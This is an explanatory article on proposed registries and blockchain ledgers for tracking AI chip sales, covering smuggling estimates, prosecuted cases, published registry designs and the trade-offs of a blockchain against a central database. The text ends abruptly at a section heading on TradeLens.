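# Global blockchain ledgers of AI chip sales: how they would work and the case against them

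## Why would anyone want a record of every AI chip sale?

A global AI chip ledger is a proposed record of every sale of the specialised processors that companies use to build and run large AI models. The chipmaker would report each chip's serial number and first buyer, and each later owner would report the next sale, so a government or an international body could work out who holds which chips. Supporters want to use the ledger to catch chips on their way to countries barred from buying them under export rules, above all China, and to check that all countries, including the United States, keep to an agreed limit or pause on AI development. Some supporters would put the record on a blockchain.

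People in this debate mix up several ideas. A chip registry is an official record of who owns which AI chips. A ledger is the list of transfers that the registry's keeper uses to work out who owns each chip now. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, so that nobody can change an old entry without the other holders noticing. Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places. Remote disable, which critics call a kill switch, lets someone other than the operator stop a chip from working.

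Registries, blockchains, location checks and off switches are separate things. A registry can be an ordinary government database with no blockchain. A blockchain of sales records whatever buyers and sellers enter, which may not match where the chips are. Location checks don't need an off switch. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes this point about the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require such checks. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, worries that foreign customers will distrust both location checks and off switches.

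### Why count chips?

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, first built for computer graphics) and Google's TPUs. Training a model means passing enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. One chip would take too long to do that much arithmetic, so developers connect thousands and run them as one machine.

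In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Those are files, and anyone who has a file can give it away and still keep it. A chip is a physical object that its holder can keep other people from using. Its speed is easy to measure, so a count of chips puts a ceiling on how much computation their owner can do with them. Big clusters also draw a great deal of power, which makes them hard to hide. The paper examines an international chip registry among other policies, although its 19 authors disagree about which of them they would want. They also accept that counting chips has limits, because some narrow models with dangerous abilities need little computing power and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

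### Where today's records stop

Nvidia designs the H100 chip. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, prints the circuits on silicon using machines from the Dutch company ASML. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. A packaging firm then encloses the bare silicon, connects it and tests it. A server maker such as Super Micro or Lenovo fits the chip onto a board inside a server, usually alongside seven others. The server goes to a data centre, often through a distributor, and some years later the owner may sell it through a reseller.

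Very few companies work at the start of the AI chip supply chain. The magazine Asterisk counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world that could make advanced AI chips in 2023. It put the shares of Nvidia, Intel and Google in their own types of AI processor at roughly 70 to 100 per cent, though Google's share means little, since nobody else makes TPUs. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove. A registry could therefore list nearly every new chip using reports from only a handful of firms. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, already makes use of this concentration. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for foundries and packaging firms.

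Sales become harder to trace further down the supply chain. The Wire China used court documents to trace one order through Hao Global, a Texas reseller. On 15 January 2025, a company named Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, the reseller's owner, Alan Hsu, paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards holding 800 H100 chips and 1,600 of the newer H200 chips. On paper, an American company was buying servers from an established supplier. Hsu and his company have since pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of these chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

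Other smugglers route chips through a third country. Erich Grunewald, who researches the governance of computing power, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China, after which the shell company disappears. The US exporter's records of its own sale are complete and accurate, but they don't show that the chips went on to China.

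In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that BIS require a notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. These notices would in effect form a ledger. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, proposes starting earlier in a chip's journey with certified distributors, approved shippers and digital waybills, because smugglers combine several tricks and each one makes the others harder to spot.

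Nvidia disputes that there is much of a gap. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that company spokesman John Rizzo said Nvidia's controls also cover second-hand sales of older chips. Rizzo added that a data centre full of smuggled chips would be hard to build and would get no repairs or support. The US government has nonetheless widened its own checks. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November 2026 that requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports. These measures produce more reports, but they do not create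 a running list of who owns each chip.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China have risen steeply. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or at most a few thousand, would enter China that year. For 2024, CNAS estimated about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The most recent estimate, from the research institute Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents measure chips by their speed relative to an H100; the number of physical chips is lower, around 466,000. If the central figure is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power.

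These figures are all estimates. CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges to see how much the answers vary. The model included two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, order large volumes directly from server makers and pass on part of them. The inputs came largely from investigations by six news outlets. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces, found 132 listings for controlled chips and inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

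Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It separately multiplied the number of vendors in China by the volume each might sell. The results overlap, with medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. But the vendor model closely follows earlier work by CNAS, so agreement with CNAS's estimate is weak confirmation.

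Estimates of smuggling also depend heavily on the share that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the upper end of its range as 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a footnote. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. It seems safe to conclude that smuggling grew from a small trade into one worth billions of dollars. But nobody outside the trade can tell whether the true figure is 300,000 or a million, partly because there are no ownership records.

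The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 24,000 chips. Demand for smuggled chips was probably unusually high during those months because Washington had also restricted the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China. Some of the same hardware may appear in the later Super Micro indictment, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

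### What prosecutors allege

In the largest case, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the direction of two of the defendants, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China. Epoch AI's model assumes the latter figure was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Super Micro has not been charged and says the alleged conduct breached its policies.

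EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025. Prosecutors say the machines on display were dummies and the real ones had already left. That December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and others were allegedly recorded using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. A sales ledger would have accurately recorded the order from Southeast Asia but not any later diversion, because smugglers would not report it. It would have given inspectors a list of serial numbers to look for, but the list would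 help only if they read the numbers from the chips rather than from stickers.

Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. In November 2025, Florida prosecutors charged four people over exports through Janford Realtor, a front company that had never completed a property deal. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three defendants meant to send chips through Thailand. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and third countries to get servers to China. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip entered China.

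### Two purposes, two ledgers

A ledger is attractive for export enforcement because BIS has few people and much to watch. Its whole budget was $191 million when CNAS wrote in 2025, and CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice what BIS spends in a year on enforcing export controls. A record of transfers would show investigators which buyers could no longer account for their chips. For this purpose, it need not cover chips that Huawei makes in China, or perhaps those that American firms buy and keep at home. It could also miss a lot of smuggling and still be worth having, since each case it exposed would make smuggling more expensive and riskier. Its value depends on Washington continuing to want the controls, a point that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made to Transformer about location checks and that applies equally to a sales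 record.

Verifying an international limit or pause requires a much broader record. It must cover Chinese-made chips as well as Nvidia's, whether American or Chinese companies own them, and include chips bought before the record began. It must also show when chips break or are scrapped, because a party could otherwise report a working chip as destroyed.

Small errors matter more too. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of some 22 million at the end of 2025. A ledger that accounted for 99.9 per cent of them would leave about 22,000 unexplained. That is a small fraction of what a leading AI company owns, but enough for a serious training run. Whether such a run would break an agreement depends on the agreement's limit.

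The two uses also differ in who has to believe the record. The United States can run an export ledger by itself, using its own officials and courts. Under a treaty, China and the United States would each have to trust entries about the other's data centres. If either government hosted the database, the other would wonder who had edited it. That worry, more than smuggling, is why a blockchain appeals to people.

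## What has been proposed, and by whom?

Researchers have been designing registers of AI chips since at least 2023, and nearly all of the published proposals would keep the records in an ordinary database rather than a blockchain. Researchers disagree more about who should run a register. Some would leave it to the US government, others to a group of governments or an independent non-profit.

### Two designs from 2023

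*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check whether anyone has trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training, and the chip's owner would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare the saved copies with the owner's records. These checks work only if the inspectors know about every chip the owner has, so Shavit added a "chip owner directory".

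Record-keeping would start at the foundry. Companies would account for every wafer, the disc of silicon on which a foundry prints many chips, as it went for cutting and packaging. If any silicon disappeared, whoever held it last would be responsible. When a finished chip reached its owner, its unique number would go into the directory under the owner's name, and the owner would have to report later resales and damage. Shavit thought no single government could monitor the whole supply chain, so he proposed a consortium of governments that would act for its members much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it inspects nuclear sites. The directory would exclude gaming processors. It might also exclude data-centre chips that individuals buy, as long as they remained a small share of the total.

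Shavit accepted that his directory would start out incomplete, because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and governments might never find some of them. Inspectors could therefore hope to catch only training runs too big for the untracked chips. He expected the missing chips to matter less as they fell behind newer ones.

Later that year, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that BIS run a trial registry of exported chips, which the United States could start by itself. Tim Fist of CNAS led the working paper, the source of the think tank's first smuggling estimate, with Erich Grunewald as co-author. BIS would attach a reporting duty to export licences it would normally grant anyway, as it already did for some high-performance computers. Owners would then have to report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip.

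BIS would draw chip numbers from the registry every two weeks and tell the owners to post those chips to one of 30 US commercial offices around the world. Staff would check each chip's number, look for signs of tampering and return the chip within a day or two. Fist and Grunewald calculated that if smugglers had taken 10,000 of a million controlled chips abroad, about 460 inspections a year would give BIS a 90 per cent chance of drawing at least one smuggled chip within six months. So few inspections are needed because a single missing chip is enough to start an investigation. With ten million chips abroad, BIS would need around 5,000 inspections a year.

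The costs look modest. CNAS put a trial at under $1 million and a full programme at about $11 million a year, roughly 5 per cent of BIS's 2023 budget. Data centres already replace 10 to 100 times as many chips because of hardware faults as the programme would inspect. An owner who failed to produce a chip could face an investigation, a visit from officials and a temporary ban on buying more.

Fist and Grunewald also suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as these made up only a small part of the market. The exemption would spare universities and small firms, but eight chips fill a server, and smugglers already spread their orders among shell companies.

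### Who should keep the register?

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues drew on both designs to describe an international registry. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of a cutting-edge chip to a ledger, which auditors could use to detect diversion and work out who was liable. Sastry and colleagues did not choose a body to run the registry, and they acknowledged unsolved problems, including how to build an identifier into each chip cheaply without harming the chip. They mentioned physically unclonable functions, which identify a chip by tiny irregularities left by manufacturing.

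Their other reservations were political. Before anyone set up a registry, they wanted to know whose privacy the tracking would invade, what a corrupt or oppressive government could do with the information, and how far small buyers could be left out. But they pointed out that governments already track people across borders, and that American businesses must report cash payments of more than $10,000. The comparison is imperfect, because a cash report goes to the business's own government, whereas an international registry might show a company's purchases to a rival state.

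*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), published in April 2024 by the research group Convergence Analysis, proposed an American register. BIS would require manufacturers to register their high-end AI chips and owners to report transfers. Cheng also considered adding security features to the chips themselves, but thought they would be hard to build and could probably be bypassed. Registration at the factory seemed comparatively easy to him because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market, so BIS would need only two or three companies to cooperate.

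Requiring reports of resales abroad would be much harder. Cheng found no precedent for the United States making two foreign companies report a sale between them. To do so, the United States would have to stretch the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers, including suppliers of future AI chips. Cheng expected US allies to see this as overreach.

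Cheng also expected the executive branch to take an interest soon because of US competition with China over AI, though he thought a gridlocked Congress was unlikely to pass a law. The US government has since added reporting requirements but has not created a continuously updated register. Cheng's prediction that registration would reduce smuggling almost immediately looks optimistic, given the sticker-swapping that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

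Another proposal would create a non-profit called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. Manufacturers would send it each new chip's identifier. The buyer, and ideally the seller, would then confirm each sale within a set period, such as seven days. Requiring the buyer's confirmation stops a seller from reporting a sale while keeping the chip. OHGOOD would also check who really owned the companies involved, to make shell companies less useful.

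Unlike the other proposals, OHGOOD would record rentals as well as sales and publish its register by default. Recording rentals matters because AI developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies, so a list of owners might name Microsoft but not the company training a model on Microsoft's chips. Publishing the register would let outside researchers study it and spot suspicious holdings. Thieves and hostile governments could study it too, so the proposal allows for delaying or withholding sensitive entries.

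To encourage honest reporting, OHGOOD could collect a deposit of perhaps 5 per cent of a chip's price, or $2,000 on a $40,000 chip, and return it to the current owner over five years. Investigators could treat an unclaimed deposit as a sign that a chip might have changed hands in secret. But a smuggler could accept the loss of $2,000 as a business expense, while a start-up buying 10,000 chips would have to find an extra $20 million. The deposit seems more useful for detecting secret sales than for deterring them.

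### Registers for a treaty or a pause

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, returned to Shavit's original problem of how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. They proposed that data-centre operators tell a central regulator which AI chips they own and where the chips are. A sale would require an update naming the new owner. They rated such a registry highly feasible and thought it could be ready in less than a year, while location checks carried out by the chips themselves would take two to four years.

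Scher and Thiergart based that rating on the assumption that governments already strongly wanted an agreement, but getting them to want one is most of the difficulty. Setting up a register is also much quicker than filling it. They noted that millions of AI chips were already in use and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. Finding them would take new laws, help from the manufacturers and perhaps spies.

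Governments could instead register data centres. Operators would declare each site and its contents, and inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the declared chips was there. If visits were too infrequent to catch chips being moved, sites could also have cameras and guarded exits. Scher and Thiergart suggested gathering the world's AI chips into a small number of sites to make monitoring easier. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

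However, a register of declared sites can't reveal undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart thought a search for hidden data centres might work if the ones that mattered held more than 50,000 chips. But developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads a single training run over several sites, so a group of sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together exceed a limit. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommended watching both chips and data centres but relying mainly on the chips.

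Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, built on that work to design what they call a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could halt the training of very powerful models. Co-author Joep Meindertsma belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The plan has two separate records. Chipmakers, foundries and suppliers would report the production, specifications and sales of high-performance chips to a global supply registry. A chain-of-custody database would then track each finished chip's successive owners, location and declared use.

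An international body would maintain both records, and national governments would impose most of the penalties. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggested fines, seizures, market bans and the loss of export rights. Governments could also cut off an offender's software updates, chipmaking tools or even electricity. Al Ramiah and colleagues said they were describing what a pause would require and were not assuming that governments were ready for one.

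### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Which chips | Who reports | What they record | Who may read it | Who runs it | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Data-centre AI chips | Foundries, handlers and owners | Each chip's owner, resale and damage | Governments checking compliance | Consortium of governments | Investigation; the last holder answers for missing silicon |
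| Fist and Grunewald | Controlled chips exported from the US | Exporters and owners | Owner, resale, loss and destruction | BIS | BIS | Investigation, site visit, possible ban on buying more |
| Sastry and colleagues | Cutting-edge AI chips | Producers, sellers and resellers | Every transfer | Policymakers and auditors | Left open | Liability for diversion |
| Cheng | High-end AI chips | Manufacturers and owners | Manufacture and transfers | US government | BIS | Possible loss of American suppliers |
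| OHGOOD | Chips useful for high-risk training | Manufacturers, buyers, sellers and cloud companies | Sales, rentals, loss and destruction | Everyone, by default | International non-profit | Lost deposit, fines, possible loss of access to chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | AI chips in data centres | Data-centre operators | Owner and location | Central regulator | Central regulator | Outside the study's scope |
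| Al Ramiah and colleagues: supply registry | Chips above a performance threshold | Chipmakers, foundries and suppliers | Output, specifications and sales | International body and national regulators | International body | Fines, market bans, loss of export rights |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: custody database | Chips above a performance threshold | Manufacturers and owners | Serial number, owners, location and declared use | International body and national regulators | International body | Seizure; loss of updates, tools or power |

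Many of the penalties threaten an offender's future supply of chips. Losing that supply would seriously hurt a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but it would matter much less to a shell company that plans to disappear after one delivery, or to a Chinese developer that can turn to Huawei. A register aimed at smugglers would need to be backed by criminal prosecution, and one aimed at states would work only if those states wanted the agreement to last.

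### Where a blockchain comes in

Of the proposals in the table, only the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes a blockchain, and they treat it as optional. They suggest that inspectors of the supply registry could use "blockchain-based chip serialization", which means recording a unique number for each chip on a blockchain so that officials in different countries can track it. They also want chipmakers to log each batch of wafers on a "potentially blockchain-based" ledger, which regulators would use to enforce production limits.

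The chain-of-custody database is the part of their plan closest to a global ledger of chip sales, and they chose to make it centralised. Where they do suggest a blockchain, they don't say who would hold the copies, who could add entries or how anyone would correct a mistake. Supporters can fairly cite the paper as evidence that people have proposed the idea, but it doesn't give enough detail for an engineer to build the system.

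Nobody seems to have published a fuller design for a blockchain register of AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys ways to control AI chips and compares a chip registry to the accounts states keep of nuclear material. It rates registries as feasible in the near term and mentions blockchain serialisation as someone else's proposal. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has suggested that AI chips should need a weekly signature to keep running, but his scheme would not record their sale.

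*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether a register would still work if developers spread their training over many sites. Distributed training is less efficient and so needs more chips, which makes it harder to stay outside a register that covers most of the world's supply. But newer methods let developers combine different types of hardware, so a company could add old, unregistered chips to its registered ones and exceed a legal limit without the regulator noticing. A blockchain would not help, because it would have no record of the old chips.

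No government appears to have adopted a blockchain register of AI chips. The Chip Security Act takes another approach, which Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes as making companies verify that their chips remain in authorised locations.

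## How would the ledger work, and what would a blockchain add?

The proposals are similar enough to show how a chip ledger would work, from the factory to an audit. An ordinary database could handle every step. A blockchain would change who keeps the record and how they agree on what goes into it.

### Giving each chip an identity

Anyone can copy a serial number printed on a sticker, so a secret key inside the chip is a much stronger form of identification. This private key stays in the chip, and a matching public key goes into the ledger. The factory can store the private key by permanently blowing microscopic fuses in the silicon.

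To check a chip, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the inspector confirms the signature with the public key. The inspector picks a new number each time, so replaying an old answer doesn't work. Nvidia's H100 already has a fused key, which customers can use to confirm that their software is running on genuine hardware.

A chip can also derive its key from a physically unclonable function. One common method uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Small manufacturing flaws bias each cell toward one value, so the pattern differs between chips but stays nearly the same for any one chip. Error correction turns that pattern into a stable key. The key doesn't exist while the chip is off, which makes it harder to steal. But heat and age change some of the cells, and the designer has to allow for that over the chip's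 working life.

The key must be on the same piece of silicon as the AI processor. A separate security chip costs less than a dollar, but a smuggler could unsolder it and put it on another board. If the maker generates the private key and loads it into the chip, a foreign government might suspect that the maker kept a copy and could fake the chip's responses. Generating the key inside the chip reduces that risk, although outsiders still have to trust the design.

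An electronic check would expose the kind of dummy server prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, because a dummy has no key. A more sophisticated dummy could pass the inspector's number over the internet to the real chip in another country and send back the answer, unless the inspector disconnected the machine or timed its replies. A laboratory with a government's resources might also extract a key from a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that designers should therefore aim to make tampering detectable rather than impossible, much as nuclear inspectors do with their equipment.

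### The life of an entry

The maker's first entry would give the chip's public key, model and date of manufacture, and name the maker as owner. When the maker sells the chip, it signs a transfer to the buyer, and the ledger shows the chip as in transit. Ownership changes only when the buyer signs to confirm that the chip has arrived. If the buyer doesn't sign by the deadline, auditors know to ask where the chip is.

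SLAFKA, a Finnish prototype that tracks nuclear material on a blockchain, already works like this. A site can see material on its way but can't change the record until it accepts delivery. If the shipment weighs less than the sender claimed, the site must enter a new measurement separately, so both figures stay on the record. The Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* presents this as a possible solution to "transit matching", which means pairing one site's report of a shipment with another's report of its arrival.

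Chips pass through more hands than nuclear fuel does. A distributor can't unpack thousands of chips and plug each one in to test its key, so it would sign for sealed boxes. The first electronic check might come only when a data centre switched the chips on. Until then, the ledger would depend on labels and paperwork, and smugglers operate in this part of the supply chain.

Server makers would need to record which eight chips went into each server. If an owner exchanged a failed chip for a new one, the ledger would have to record both the return and the replacement. Otherwise, the owner could claim that a working chip had failed and keep both. The ledger might also cover rentals, perhaps only those above a certain size. Because customers can rent chips by the hour, cloud companies' billing software would then have to report rentals automatically.

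A lost or stolen chip should stay on the ledger as missing, so inspectors can recognise it if it turns up. Recording a chip as destroyed needs stronger evidence, such as a witness or the remains of the chip. If somebody makes a mistake, they add a correction and leave the original entry in place.

Sales to countries outside the scheme would be hard to record. SLAFKA's designers had the same problem with exported nuclear material, because they could not delete it from a permanent record or leave it without an owner. They listed the national regulator as the nominal owner and added a code for the destination country. A chip ledger could do the same, but auditors would learn nothing more about the chip after its export.

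### An audit in numbers

Suppose a maker records 10,000 new chips. It sells 6,000 to a cloud company called Ash and 4,000 to another called Birch, and Birch resells 500 to a third company, Cedar. An inspector then visits Birch and finds 3,400 chips.

| Company | Received | Passed on | Ledger balance | Inspector's count | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | Not inspected | Unknown |
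| Birch | 4,000 | 500 | 3,500 | 3,400 | 100 |
| Cedar | 500 | 0 | 500 | Not inspected | Unknown |

Each company should have its opening stock, plus the chips it received, minus those it passed on or destroyed. Birch began with none, so it should have 3,500. The missing 100 may have an innocent explanation, such as a delivery that the buyer hasn't signed for or a repair that nobody recorded. The ledger lists chips individually, so the inspector can tell Birch which 100 are missing and ask about each one.

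As in CNAS's proposed inspections, an inspector can detect that chips are missing by checking a random sample. If 100 of the 3,500 chips are missing, the chance that every chip in a random sample of *n* is present is roughly (3,400 ÷ 3,500)^*n*. For a sample of 100, that is about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. A full count is needed only to find out how many are missing.

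Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation. Countries divide their nuclear sites into "material balance areas", record what enters and leaves each area, and regularly measure what is there. They call any difference between the records and the measurements "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal with powders and liquids because no measurement is exact, so inspectors use statistics to judge whether it looks suspicious. Chips are easier because people can count them, so the difference should be zero.

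In other respects, chips are harder to track than nuclear material. Finland had 16 material balance areas in 2019, and its regulator carried out about 40 inspections a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that factories make millions of AI chips a year, that the chips are easy to carry, and that companies use them for many ordinary purposes. They conclude that a custody system would have to be automated and worldwide.

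Accounts can also balance when they are false. Suppose Birch and Cedar both sign a record of a resale of 600 chips when only 500 changed hands. Birch's balance falls to 3,400, which matches the inspector's count, and the 100 missing chips now appear on Cedar's books. An inspector would have to visit Cedar to notice. If Cedar is a shell company that has closed, the ledger gives investigators a name, a date and a list of missing chips to start from, but it doesn't recover the chips.

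This is why Al Ramiah and colleagues want inspectors to make surprise visits and to compare the register with factory logs, customs and shipping papers, and large users' purchase records. In the example, a shipping document might show that Cedar received 500 chips rather than 600. Forging the shipping papers as well would involve more people and leave more evidence.

Auditors also need to check the number of working chips the maker first reports. Suppose it ordered 200 wafers with room for 60 chips on each, or 12,000 in all, and reported 10,000 as working and 2,000 as defective. If it had hidden 200 working chips among the rejects, 85 per cent of the chips would work, not the reported 83 per cent. Production runs can easily vary by that much, so auditors couldn't detect the fraud from the factory's totals alone. They would have to test some of the rejects or watch the maker destroy them.

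### How a permissioned blockchain reaches agreement

A blockchain groups entries into blocks and links them with hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find other data that gives the same hash. Each block contains the hash of the block before it. If somebody later changed Birch's resale from 500 to 600, the hash of that block would no longer match the one stored in the next block.

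The links reliably expose tampering only if other organisations hold their own copies, which wouldn't match an altered one. Someone who controlled the only copy could alter a record, recalculate every later hash and leave a chain that looked intact.

On a permissioned blockchain, an agreed group of organisations keeps the copies. For a chip ledger, these could be national regulators and an international agency. When Birch submits a transfer, each keeper's computer checks that Birch owns the chips, that both companies' signatures are valid and that nobody has reported the chips destroyed. If enough keepers approve, they all add the transfer to the next block.

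The number of approvals a block needs depends on how many keepers might cheat. A standard method lets a group of 3*f* + 1 keepers cope with *f* dishonest or broken ones, provided 2*f* + 1 approve each block. With seven keepers, *f* is two and five must approve. Any two groups of five have at least three members in common. At most two keepers are dishonest, so at least one of those three is honest and won't approve two conflicting versions of the ledger.

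Because each entry would need approval from five of the seven governments, the ledger would stop if three walked out. If five were close allies, they could add whatever they liked, and the other two could only protest and show their own copies. If the United States and China were the only keepers, each would need the other's approval for every entry. They could get much the same result without a blockchain if both signed each entry and kept a copy.

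### Is a blockchain better than a database?

A blockchain wouldn't stop Birch and Cedar from recording their false sale. Both signatures would be valid, so seven honest governments would accept the false record and each store a copy. SLAFKA has the same limitation and still needs inspectors to compare its records with the nuclear material. The extra copies also wouldn't protect against stolen keys, because a thief with Birch's signing key could submit transfers that the keepers couldn't distinguish from real ones.

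A blockchain would add protection against a dishonest ledger keeper. According to an article from the Stanley Center, its one specific achievement is letting parties that distrust one another share data without a central authority. This protection matters mainly for a treaty register, and even there two simpler designs provide much of it.

One option is a central database of signed entries. Its keeper can't invent a sale without the buyer's and seller's private keys, but could still delete a sale or show different records to different governments. To guard against this, the keeper could send every government a hash of the whole database each day. A government that had saved yesterday's hash could demand proof that yesterday's records were still there, and governments could compare hashes to check that they had all seen the same version.

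The other is a public append-only log, which lets the keeper add entries but not secretly remove them. Web browsers rely on similar logs to help expose fraudulent website certificates. The keeper combines the hashes of all the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, which it signs and publishes. In a log of ten million chips, 24 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is included. Cryptography can hide the contents of the entries from the public.

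| | Signed central database | Public append-only log | Permissioned blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | One keeper | One keeper | Several keepers, by agreement |
| How a rewrite comes to light | Governments compare saved hashes | Anyone compares published hashes | The other keepers' copies don't match |
| Can one keeper block an entry? | Yes | Yes | No, if enough others approve it |
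| Can one keeper shut it down? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it detect a false sale that both sides sign? | No | No | No |

The case for a blockchain therefore rests on the third and fourth rows. If Washington hosted the only register, Beijing might fear that American officials would refuse to record Chinese purchases or switch the register off during a dispute. Shared control removes that power from any one government, but it requires several governments to run secure systems, agree on software updates and settle disputes about who may join.

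A blockchain seems worth those drawbacks only if several rival governments want a common register and can't agree on anyone to host it. States already send accounts of their nuclear material to a central host, the IAEA, for a similar purpose. In Finland's case, the national regulator, the European Commission and the IAEA kept separate databases and didn't compare the balances, so errors could go unnoticed for long periods. A shared ledger could help with that, but so could a common database.

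### SLAFKA: nuclear material

Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, developed SLAFKA with the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They presented it in Helsinki in March 2020. It had six imaginary users: two nuclear power companies, an underground store for spent fuel, and a national, a regional and an international regulator.

Each site could see only material that it held or was about to receive. The regulators could see everything, except that the international regulator couldn't see exactly where a site kept its material. Whenever anybody moved or changed a batch, the system marked it as unverified until a regulator checked it again. The design suggests that a shared ledger can give different members different views, which a chip ledger would also need to do.

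SLAFKA didn't test joint approval of entries, the feature that would matter most between rivals. Only the computer proposing an entry checked that it was valid, so in theory a member could have approved its own invalid entry. The designers left out the rules for joint approval because nobody had worked out what nuclear regulators would want. They also didn't try to secure the prototype to the standard that real nuclear records require.

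All of SLAFKA's sites were in one country. *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) tested a related system on an imaginary fuel supply between two countries, with national and international regulators taking part. SLAFKA seems to have remained a prototype. Its forms followed EU rules from 2005, and anyone reviving it would have to follow *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025) instead.

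### TradeLens: shipping containers

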